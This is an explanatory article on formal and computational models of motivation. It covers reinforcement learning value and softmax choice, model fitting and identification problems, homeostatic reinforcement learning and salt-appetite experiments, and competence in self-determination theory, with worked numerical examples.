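# Formal models of motivation and goal-directed preference in people and artificial agents

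## What a formal model of motivation contains and how it is tested

Motivation is the set of processes that start, direct and sustain behaviour towards an outcome. Psychologists have mostly explained it in words. Drive theory traces behaviour to bodily needs, expectancy theory to the chance that effort will bring the desired result, and self-determination theory to psychological needs such as feeling competent. A formal model turns such an explanation into equations or a computer program. Anyone can then work out what the model predicts an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) will do in a given situation, and compare the prediction with what the agent does.

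The definition covers three tasks. An agent has to value outcomes, because a meal, a finished essay and a medal are not worth the same to it. It has to select a goal, because it can rarely pursue everything it values at once. And it has to persist when the work gets dull or something else comes up. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Many people, for example, value fitness and decide in January to train for it, but stop by February. A single score for how motivated someone is does not show which task they failed at.

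Most formal models of motivation use mathematics that was developed without the word "motivation". Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, compared the vocabulary of psychology with that of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. They found no applicable definition of "motivation" in reinforcement learning.

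### Directions and quantities

A typical verbal prediction is that people work harder for goals they value more. It gives a direction but no amount, so a very weak link between value and effort confirms it as well as a strong one does. *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026) notes that verbal theories often allow only hypotheses of the form "x will correlate positively with y", whereas a formal theory can state that x = y + b. If a model predicts that someone will go running on 73 evenings out of 100 and she goes on 95, the result is evidence against the model, although it would still support the verbal theory.

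Deterding and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists doubt equations will ever describe behaviour that depends so much on its setting. Numbers can also give a false impression of rigour. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any result after the fact, but it then predicts no more than the verbal statement it replaced. Much of the testing procedure described below is meant to detect this problem.

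### State, action, reward and value

Suppose Ruth has her evenings free and wants to be able to run five kilometres without stopping and play one song through on the guitar without a mistake. In reinforcement learning terms, her *state* is everything about the present that is relevant to her decision, such as her fitness, how much of the song she knows and whether it is raining. Her *actions* are going for a run, practising, or staying on the sofa. A *reward* is the number she receives when something good happens, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve probabilities ("run if it is dry; if not, practise four times out of five").

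*Value* is the total reward she can expect from here on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the run is one week away and will bring a reward of 1.2, the song is two weeks away and will bring 1.6, and Ruth is very impatient, with γ = 0.5 per week. The run is then worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to her today and the song 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, so she should go running even though she would enjoy the song more. With γ = 0.9, the run is worth 1.08 and the song about 1.30, so she should choose the guitar.

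Agents seldom know such values in advance. The simplest learning rule adjusts the value Q of an option after each outcome r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that error that is added to the old value. If an option valued at 0.6 gives no reward and α is 0.1, its value falls to 0.54.

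### What counts as a goal

None of this defines a goal, and researchers disagree on the definition. Migó and Treadway (2026), in *What's the Goal?*, list several definitions in use. A goal can be a target state, such as Ruth having played the song through without a slip. It can be a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome, so that a performance with one slip scores higher than one that collapses in the second verse. Other researchers treat a goal as a sub-policy, a routine that runs over many steps until it ends, such as tuning up, playing the hard bars slowly, playing the whole song and stopping at nine. Others mean a task set, the cues and responses that matter for now, which for Ruth while she plays include the chord chart but not the weather. Some mean something closer to a habit that behaviour keeps falling back into.

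The definition of a goal affects how a model explains the same behavior. Suppose Ruth plays the song with one slip and puts the guitar away, content. If her goal is a target state, she stopped short of it. If it is a reward function, she may have found the result good enough. If it is a sub-policy, she stopped because her practice ends at nine o'clock. According to Migó and Treadway, most researchers would accept that a goal limits which outcomes an agent values, which states and actions are relevant, and how far ahead the agent looks.

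Standard reinforcement learning takes all of that as given. An engineer or experimenter writes down the reward function, and the agent has to work out how to collect the reward. Molinaro and Collins show what this leaves out with an example of two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. The skiers notice different features of the slope, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding, so a modeler has to know a skier's goal before defining the states, actions and rewards.

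The omission can also mislead researchers in the laboratory. A volunteer in a gambling task may care less about the money than about avoiding mistakes. If researchers use a model that assumes she wants money, they could mistake her caution for poor learning, even though she is learning well toward a different goal. Migó and Treadway suspect that such misreadings explain some of the inconsistent findings on learning in depression and anxiety. They cite experiments in which reframing the goal changed people's fitted learning rates. Their claim about patients is still a proposal, and they list the predictions that would test it.

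### How a test works

**The task must distinguish between the candidate models.** The standard guide is *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019). Its running example is a game of 1,000 plays on two slot machines, one paying out on 20 per cent of plays and the other on 80 per cent. One candidate model repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not. Another ignores payouts and tends to repeat its recent choices, and a third learns values by the rule given above. After a losing play, the first model switches machines while the second tends to repeat its choice, so behaviour after losses can distinguish the two. Wilson and Collins advise simulating every candidate before recruiting participants. If the simulated players all behave alike, the experiment cannot distinguish the models and needs a new design.

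**A choice rule.** Values alone do not produce behaviour, and real agents do not always take the best option. The usual bridge is the softmax rule, which turns differences in value into probabilities. For Ruth's two goals it reads:

P(run) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_run − V_song)))

The parameter β is her choice sensitivity. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she takes the better option more reliably. If the run has a value of 0.6 and the guitar 0.4, a β of 5 gives a 73.1 per cent chance that she chooses the run and a 26.9 per cent chance that she chooses the guitar. At β = 10 the chances are 88.1 and 11.9 per cent.

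The randomness may represent carelessness or deliberate exploration. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that economists reach the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option but has temporary reasons that the observer cannot see. A low β can therefore reflect how little the observer knows about the chooser, rather than confusion on her part.

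**Likelihood.** Ruth runs on two evenings and practises the guitar on the third. The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability it gives to that sequence of choices. At β = 5 the likelihood is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144, and at β = 10 it is 0.092, so the lower setting fits the three evenings better. Fitting a model means searching for the setting with the highest likelihood. In this example the best setting is β ≈ 3.47, which gives a run a probability of two thirds and has a likelihood of 0.148. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of a thousand probabilities is too small for a computer to handle well.

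**A penalty for flexibility.** A fair coin gives Ruth's three evenings a likelihood of 0.125, only slightly worse than the fitted softmax, and a coin has no parameter to tune. Two common scores take this into account. With L for the best likelihood, k for the number of free parameters and T for the number of choices:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln T − 2 ln L

Lower scores are better for both AIC and BIC. On three choices, the softmax model has a BIC of 4.92 and the coin model has 4.16, so BIC favors the coin model. If Ruth kept the same proportions for 300 evenings, the BIC scores would be 387.6 and 415.9, which strongly favor the softmax model. AIC favors the same model in each case. The two scores can favor different models, though, because BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data and AIC's does not. At 1,000 choices, BIC adds 6.9 per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC.

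**Held-out data.** A more direct check is to fit the model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest. Wilson and Collins illustrate the need for this with an extreme case, a "model" with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person did. It fits those choices perfectly but cannot predict new ones. Holding data back is awkward in learning tasks because each choice depends on earlier ones, which is one reason AIC and BIC remain popular.

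Before trusting a fitted parameter, a researcher can test parameter recovery by generating artificial choices from known settings and checking whether the fitting procedure finds those settings. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the value-learning model in the slot-machine game. They recovered β best between 1 and 10. Beyond that range the procedure is less accurate, because a player who nearly always takes the better machine makes much the same choices whether β is 30 or 60.

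Model recovery applies the same idea to whole models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to each dataset, and counts how often the model that produced the data is selected. When Wilson and Collins allowed very noisy players, their most complex model was selected for its own data only 30 per cent of the time. When that model was selected, however, there was a 97 per cent chance that it had produced the data, compared with 54 per cent when the model of pure random responding was selected. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, published in July 2026, reports much better recovery, with the right model selected for all sixty simulated datasets, ten from each of six models. A failed recovery means that the task, or the amount of data, cannot distinguish the models. It is not evidence about the people in the study.

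**Simulation from the fitted model.** These comparisons rank only the models that were included, so even the best one may be poor. The last step is therefore to simulate the task with the fitted model and examine its choices. Wilson and Collins describe a case from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which the good option turns bad partway through and the player must notice and switch. A model that merely repeats recent choices fitted the data better than one that responds to wins and losses. In simulation, however, the repetition model never switched, because it ignores reward. It had fitted well because the fitting procedure supplies the player's real past choices at every step, and a real player who has switched tends to keep choosing the new option. This example matters for research on persistence because simple repetition can look very much like commitment to a goal.

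### What choices alone leave open

Doubling both of Ruth's values, to 1.2 and 0.8, and halving β from 5 to 2.5 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The difference in value is now 0.4, and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, just as 5 × 0.2 = 1. The chance of a run is still 73.1 per cent, and the likelihood of her three evenings is still 0.144. Because the two versions give the same probability for every choice between these goals, more evenings of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data determine the product of β and the difference in value but not either factor separately.

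Such rescaling hardly matters for ranking one person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it unproblematic because the order of preference stays the same. It becomes a problem when researchers compare people. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, wanted to know whether people who report little pleasure respond less to rewards or learn less from them. They pooled 392 sessions of a task in which participants judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth, and in which correct answers of one kind earned money more often. Their model had a learning rate and a reward sensitivity, which is the subjective size of a reward.

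Those two parameters are separable in principle, because the learning rate determines how fast values change and reward sensitivity determines where they settle. Their estimates still partly traded off, with a correlation of −0.41 across sessions. Anhedonic symptoms were associated with lower reward sensitivity but showed no reliable link to the learning rate. However, Huys and colleagues left β out of their model, and they point out that it could have replaced reward sensitivity exactly. A weaker response to reward and noisier choice therefore cannot be distinguished with this task, although they would mean quite different things for a patient.

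Rescaling is the mildest form of the difficulty. Ruth's values of 0.6 and 0.4 came from impatience, but other histories lead to the same numbers. The run is still one week away and the song two:

| Behind the choice | Reward (run / song) | Believed chance of success (run / song) | γ per week | Value today (run / song) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 1.2 / 1.6 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Doubt | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
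| Taste | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

The impatient Ruth and the doubtful Ruth both want the song more than running, while the third Ruth prefers running. Nobody could tell the three apart from how they spend their evenings.

Changing Ruth's circumstances can distinguish the three versions of her. If the song is brought forward to next week, the impatient Ruth switches to the guitar (0.8 against 0.6), while the other two don't change. The doubtful Ruth switches if she is convinced that success is certain. Research on inferring preferences uses a similar method. Rawat and Rust describe how an analyst can recover an agent's rewards by watching it in two sufficiently different environments, or recover its beliefs when its rewards are already known. Tennis servers are an example of the second case, because they almost certainly want to win.

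These methods still need an assumption about how the agent plans. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that people add up reward over the whole future and then choose by a softmax. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, instead assumed limited foresight whose depth varies with the situation. They used data from 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in the first task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the second. These large gains show that the planning assumption matters, but they do not prove that the inferred reward is the true one, because a different pairing of reward and planning might predict actions equally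 well.

Someone still learning a task breaks the usual assumption in another way, because her early mistakes look like preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for some methods of inferring a learner's preferences, given assumptions about how the learner improves, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

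Without an assumption about how an agent plans, it is impossible to infer what the agent wants from its behaviour. Suppose Ruth runs every evening. She may want to run and plan well, want nothing and run anyway, or hate running and always choose the option she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning process would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the agent in more environments may not narrow down the possibilities. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest, as they do little more than restate the behaviour.

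It is reasonable to rule out a Ruth who always does what she likes least, but the proof shows that we can't do so just from how she spends her evenings. Every model of motivation assumes something about how sensible its subjects are, and modellers should state that assumption openly. They can rely on it somewhat less if they also use evidence other than choices. Wilson and Collins note that fitting a second measure, such as response times, further constrains a model, and Migó and Treadway suggest asking participants what they were trying to achieve. Both methods require their own assumptions, about what a slow answer means and how well people know their own goals.

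## Hunger and thirst as a return to a set point

A modeller made up the numbers for Ruth's rewards for the run and the song. For hunger and thirst, however, a physiologist can measure how much sugar, water or salt a body holds and how far each is from a healthy level. If reward depends on that distance, a modeller can calculate the reward before the animal has chosen anything.

The psychologist Clark Hull built his drive-reduction theory of motivation on this idea in 1943. According to the theory, a bodily need creates a drive, and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press again because the food made it less hungry. The theory dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s, but several observations conflicted with it. Animals often eat before they are short of anything. People work for money, which does not itself reduce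 hunger. Food that goes straight into a vein does not reward a hungry animal, although it meets the need as well as a meal would.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned Hull's theory into equations and combined it with reinforcement learning. In the model, homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its internal conditions within narrow bounds, determines the reward, and the agent learns by ordinary trial and error which actions bring it.

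### Reward as a fall in drive

The model describes the body as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Each level has a set point h*. Drive is the distance of the whole list H from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

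r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose Ruth comes home from a run, and her energy level has a set point of 10. With only one level to consider, n = 4 and m = 2 make drive the squared distance from 10. A snack of three units is then worth very different amounts depending on when she eats it:

| Level before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
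| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The size of the portion matters too. At level 4, six units bring Ruth to the set point and are worth 36, but nine units overshoot it and are worth 27. She should also dislike gambles on food, because three units for certain are worth 27 to her, while an even chance of six units or nothing is worth 18 on average.

A second need makes the snack less attractive. If Ruth is at level 4 and also six units short of water, the snack lowers her total drive from 50.9 to 37.1, so its reward is 13.8 rather than 27.

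Keramati and Gutkin match each of these properties to animal findings. Rats will press a lever more times for a single reward when they are hungrier or when the reward is larger. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But these findings confirm only the direction of each effect, which Hull's verbal theory could often have predicted too. The model makes a more specific prediction about overshoot, which is that as a portion gets bigger, its value to a hungry animal rises and then falls. In models that simply multiply hunger by the amount of food, a bigger portion is always better for a hungry animal.

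### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

The main result of the 2014 paper is that an agent which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point. The proof is short. Let the drive start at D₀ and then take the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on until it reaches zero at the set point. With discount factor γ, the total reward is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

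Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with. As long as γ is below 1, (1 − γ) is positive, so the plan with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives.

Suppose Ruth is at level 4 and considers two plans. She can eat three units now and three later, reaching 7 and then 10, or she can skip a meal, drop to level 1, and then eat nine units at once. With γ = 0.9, eating now earns 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1, and skipping the meal earns −45 + 0.9 × 81 = 27.9. The formula gives the same totals, 36 − 0.1 × 9 and 36 − 0.1 × 81.

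With γ = 1 the result fails. The factor (1 − γ) is zero, so the later drives drop out and both plans yield a total reward of exactly 36. However far Ruth lets her level fall, the eventual meal fully makes up for the loss, so an agent that does not discount has no reason to avoid nearly starving before it eats. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable.

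That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If Ruth instead paid a penalty at every step equal to the drive itself, she would prefer to eat now even with γ = 1, since the penalties would add up to 9 under one plan and 81 under the other. The proof explains only why an animal with the first kind of reward has to discount. The result is also weaker in practice for patient agents. At γ = 0.99 the two plans differ by only 0.72, so an agent that chooses a little noisily would often skip the meal. The algebra works for any quantity D that ends at zero, biological or not, so whether animals have set points has to be tested by experiment.

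### What the model reproduces

Keramati and Gutkin chose their simulations partly to answer the old objections to Hull. One objection concerns animals that act before they have any need. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, a distinctive cue came before each daily alcohol injection, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

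Hull's theory does not easily explain this, since warming up moves a healthy rat away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin gave 500 simulated agents a choice at the cue between a warming response and doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up because reward was counted over the next 24 hours, and a small rise followed by a smaller fall kept them closer to the set point overall. When the alcohol did not come, the simulated temperature overshot the set point, as it had in the rats.

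Another simulation concerns how food and water enter the body. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals first learned to press a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that could taste the water pressed the yellow key more and more, then less as their thirst went away. Animals with the stomach tube never took up pressing the yellow key.

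The model accounts for this by separating an outcome's actual effect on the body, K, from the animal's estimate of that effect on tasting, K̂. Reward depends on K̂, while fullness depends on K. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimate of zero, so it quenches thirst without teaching the animal anything. The same reasoning applies to food injected into a vein. Money is easier to explain, because in any reinforcement learning model a cue that predicts reward acquires value of its own.

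The simulated agents also learned to stay away from dangerous levels without having to visit them. They started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved at random, but each step outwards was punished, so they turned back. None strayed more than 61 units in 1,500 trials.

These simulations reproduce the shapes of published curves, but they do not fit individual animals' choices or compare rival models on held-out data. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) came closer to a proper fit in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They tuned simulated rats to match real salt-depleted rats, which drank about a tenth of their fluid from a potassium solution when a sodium solution was also available. The simulated rats' prediction errors then rose with salt depletion and fell with satiety, as did dopamine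 release in the real rats. Many neuroscientists regard dopamine, a chemical messenger, as the brain's prediction-error signal.

The dopamine match is the more informative part of that study, because a single preference score cannot determine the six parameters that Duriez and colleagues adjusted. Like rats, the agents also showed equal preference for lithium and sodium salt, but the researchers had built the model on the assumption that the two taste alike.

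### Rats that suddenly want salt

A more demanding test uses a need that the animal has never had. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they normally never run short of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever always came before a squirt of very strong salt water into the mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. Another came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

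Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, although salt water had only ever disgusted them. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the meaningless lever did not change. When they tasted the salt water again later that day, they licked their lips. Some days after their sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

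The learning rule from the previous section cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose the lever has acquired a value of −9. That value changes only when an outcome differs from the prediction, and no outcome has occurred yet when the lever first appears. If the lever then appears repeatedly without salt, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the value from −9 to −8.1, then to −7.3, and on towards zero, but never above it.

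The failure comes from storing only the value. If the rat remembers that the lever means three units of sodium, it can work out the value from its present state. The table above gives that value as −9 at a level of 10 and 27 at a level of 4. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can therefore pass the salt test if the animal stores the outcome and recalculates the reward. A version that stores only finished values for each bodily state would fail, because the rats had never been in the depleted state.

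Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a different solution. Incentive salience is the pull of a cue, the quality that makes an animal approach it and want what it signals. It builds on a suggestion that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s, that a learned cue interacts with bodily state much as food does when it tastes better to a hungry person. In the model, a factor κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and adjusts the learned reward r whenever the cue appears:

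pull of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value does not change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an unpleasant salt cue with a learned value of −1.3. If salt appetite raises κ to 5, log κ is 1.61, and adding it raises the cue's value to +0.31. Their model also has a version that multiplies r by κ, for cases where a reward only becomes stronger or weaker. Here, multiplying would give 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, which wrongly predicts that the rats would flee from the cue.

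The additive formula reproduces the reversal, but Zhang and colleagues choose between adding and multiplying according to the situation, and they do not calculate κ from the amount of salt the body lacks. With a κ of 2, the cue would still repel the rat. The model shows that an immediate reversal is possible without new learning, but it does not predict how much salt a rat must lose before it happens.

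Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, keep ordinary learning and run several copies of it side by side. The animal learns one value for the food that follows a cue, another for the water, another for the salt. To choose, it weights each value by the present need for that kind of reward and adds them up:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + m₃V₃ + …

If the salt lever has a salt value of 3 and the weight for salt is −1 in a rat that has enough salt, the lever is worth −3. When the weight changes to +1, the lever is worth 3, although no stored value has changed. In simulation, changing the weight reproduced the rats' switch, which the standard learning rule could not do.

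If Hull's drive is the squared distance from the set point, the reward for K units at level H is 2(10 − H)K − K². The first term multiplies a need by an amount, so 2(10 − H) can serve as the weight m. For Ruth's snack at level 4, the first term is 36 and the second is 9, so the reward is 27. Reward bases keep only the first term, so they are easy to learn and recombine but ignore overshooting. An experiment with very large portions could distinguish the two models.

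The reward-bases model also has a limitation. It lets a rat revalue salt immediately only if the rat was already tracking salt before it needed any, and Millidge and colleagues assume that rats evolved to do this. The assumption is reasonable for salt but much less so for an arbitrary new reward.

Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate reward types in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that was expecting either juice or banana. In 7 of the 19, the response depended on the kind of reward as well as its value. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced as many. Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two reward types, so the brain does not seem to have a separate set of dopamine neurons for each. The researchers stress that all of these data come from a single animal.

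Other evidence supports rapid revaluation in general. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that rats' dopamine response to a food cue shrank once the rats were full, without any new pairing of cue and food. Dopamine's part in salt appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to most accounts of reward, did not change rats' appetite for salt.

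The limits of the rats' flexibility are a harder problem for all three models. In earlier experiments cited by Robinson and Berridge, rats newly short of salt had to taste it in that state before they would perform actions that had once produced it. If the brain recalculated the value of everything connected with salt, those rats should have acted at once. Robinson and Berridge think the difference is whether the rats have a distinctive cue to approach. If so, the recalculation applies to the pull of cues more than to deliberate plans.

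### Need and motivation in the hypothalamus

Being short of food and being set on getting some are different things, though a single number for drive runs them together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, separated them in a model and then looked for each in the hypothalamus, the brain region that monitors the body's energy. In their model, need is the current deficit plus any change that the animal expects. Motivation starts from zero when food becomes available and builds up from need, with a constant leak:

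motivation = ∫ (a × need − leak) dt

The animal acts when motivation passes a threshold. With a = 0.5, a leak of 1 and a threshold of 10, a steady need of 6 leads to action after 5 seconds and a need of 4 after 10 seconds.

Need and motivation should change differently during a meal. When a hungry mouse sets off towards food, it expects its deficit to shrink, so need falls while motivation is still rising. If a barrier then blocks the food, need rises and motivation stays the same. If the mouse chooses to stop eating, need rises and motivation drops to zero.

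Kim and colleagues recorded calcium signals, an indirect measure of firing, from two populations of neurons in fasted mice. They ran four simple tests with four or five mice per population and between 17 and 75 trials each, and compared the models by AIC. Activity in the AgRP neurons, long known to drive eating, followed need, while activity in lateral hypothalamic neurons that respond to the hormone leptin followed motivation.

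In the simple tests, however, an inverted need signal fitted the leptin-responsive neurons about as well as motivation did, since need and motivation often move in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues therefore tested mice in a longer sequence of approaching food, eating, finishing and finding the food blocked. They recorded AgRP neurons in six mice over 56 trials and leptin-responsive neurons in four mice over 50 trials. The inverted models fitted worse in this sequence, though the samples are small.

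The result also challenges the 2014 definition of drive. AgRP activity fell when the mouse began to approach the food, before it had eaten anything, so these neurons cannot be tracking the body's actual distance from its set point.

### Appetite in depression

Some people with depression lose their appetite and others eat more than usual. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, asked whether a single change in the homeostatic model could produce both patterns. They only ran simulations and did not fit the model to patients' data. They altered interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, by varying a parameter η between 0 and 2. This parameter scales the distance between the actual level and the set point before that signal reaches the reward system.

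Uchida and colleagues simulated agents that started at level 100 with a set point of 200 and chose at each of 100 steps whether to eat. They ran each setting 40 times. Agents with weak interoception (for example, η = 0.3) got less reward each time they ate, ate less often and spent longer away from the set point. Strong interoception increased the reward from eating.

In another task, agents could eat a small meal at the foot of a mountain or use energy to climb to a large one at the top. Over 30 runs of 15 episodes per condition, strong interoception interfered with pursuing the larger meal. Uchida and colleagues link weak interoception to loss of appetite and strong interoception to overeating.

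The identification problem from the example of Ruth's evenings also applies here. The agents' learned values start at zero, so scaling every distance by η multiplies all those values by the same constant, which affects eating exactly as a change in the choice sensitivity β would. Brain recordings might help, because η changes the size of the reward signal and β does not. Until someone fits the model to patients, it offers only a hypothesis about why appetite changes in opposite directions.

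### Eating without need and wanting without liking

People who are full still eat dessert, which is hard to explain if eating serves to return the body to a set point. One of Keramati and Gutkin's two explanations is that an animal may overestimate how much a food will nourish it, as when rats work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. If the animal learns this estimate, though, the error should fade as it finds out that saccharin does not fill it up.

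They add a bonus T for very rich foods that does not depend on need. With squared distance, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If Ruth's three-unit snack is a cake with a T of 12, she behaves as though her set point were 12, and the cake is worth 3 to her when she is already full.

The bonus describes overeating but doesn't explain what causes it. By adding the bonus, Keramati and Gutkin concede that reward is more than a fall in drive. The bonus does yield one testable prediction. If two foods are equally delicious, people should overshoot their set point less when eating the one with more nutrition per bite.

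Evidence that animals can want something without liking it raises a different difficulty. The salt experiments cannot separate wanting from liking, because the depleted rats came to both want and like salt. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Repeated heavy doses of amphetamine, followed by a month's rest, raised neural firing to the second cue in particular. The response to the sugar, which Zhang and colleagues take as the sign of liking, did not increase in the same way. They see this as a model of addicts who crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

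The homeostatic model represents reward as a single number, so it cannot distinguish craving from enjoyment. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points which shift with experience might explain addiction, but they leave that for later work. They also reasonably object that incentive salience does not explain why a rat warms up when it hears the cue for alcohol, since its temperature is still normal at that point and κ is therefore 1.

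Some researchers doubt that set points exist. They think a stable body weight may be only a settling point, the level at which opposing influences such as food supply and energy use happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be rewritten mathematically as if it were reducing a drive, with the balance point as its set point. This is correct, but "set point" then means only wherever the body ends up. After a lasting change in the food supply, a body that defends a set point should return to its old level, whereas a settling point should move. In the 2014 model, the set points are fixed and their origin is attributed to evolution.

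The designer of an artificial agent specifies the set point directly, whether in a robot's reward function or in a language model's instructions. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to find red and blue food in a walled arena. Its reward was the decrease in squared distance between its levels of two nutrients and their targets, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The robot died if either nutrient level went too far out of range.

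When only unbalanced food is available, some real animals get as close as they can to the target for both nutrients, while others regulate one and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced such patterns by changing the robot's simulated metabolism or the weights on its needs, without changing the learning method. They wrote some of the relevant metabolic rules by hand, so the work shows that these rules are enough to produce the patterns, but not whether animals use them.

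A designer can give a robot a set point for anything, but animals seek some rewards, such as company and novelty, for which Keramati and Gutkin know of no corresponding regulatory system in the body. They count explaining these rewards among the main problems their theory has yet to solve.

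## The need for competence and its several formulas

Guitar practice does not correct a shortage in Ruth's body the way eating sugar or drinking water does. If she practises for its own sake and not for a separate reward, psychologists call her motivation intrinsic. The best-known theory of intrinsic motivation is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed over more than forty years. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), relatedness (feeling connected to other people) and competence (feeling effective in what one does). They should therefore enjoy an activity more, and keep it up for longer, when it satisfies these needs.

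Deterding and colleagues accept that a large body of research in schools, health care and sport supports the theory. They used competence to show what happens when a need is turned into an equation. They found that the theory's own texts support several equations, whose predictions differ even on whether a person will choose an easy task or a hard one.

### Three facets or four

Deterding and colleagues compared the definitions of competence in the theory's main books from 1985, 2002 and 2017 and found three meanings. *Effectance* is the experience of causing something to happen, even by accident. The word comes from the psychologist Robert White, who used it in 1959 to explain exploration and play. *Task performance* is doing an intended task well. *Capacity growth* is getting better at a skill or acquiring a new one.

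A person can experience each of these without the others. Video game players enjoy setting off spectacular on-screen effects even when playing badly. Players who are certain to win report feeling competent although they learn nothing. In the very difficult games known as "Soulslikes", players die repeatedly and still report learning.

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) lists a fourth facet, *skill use*, which means noticing a chance to use a skill or noticing that one is using it. The same four researchers wrote both papers. The list of four comes from a 2024 draft of their analysis, and the published version has three facets, with no separate entry for skill use. They therefore revised their reading of the texts without any new finding about people. The fourth facet still marks a real distinction, because Ruth uses her guitar skills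 even on an evening when she plays badly.

### Formulas for the facets

Reinforcement learning researchers have built many agents that explore and practise without outside reward. Their work provides at least one candidate equation for each facet of the need for competence.
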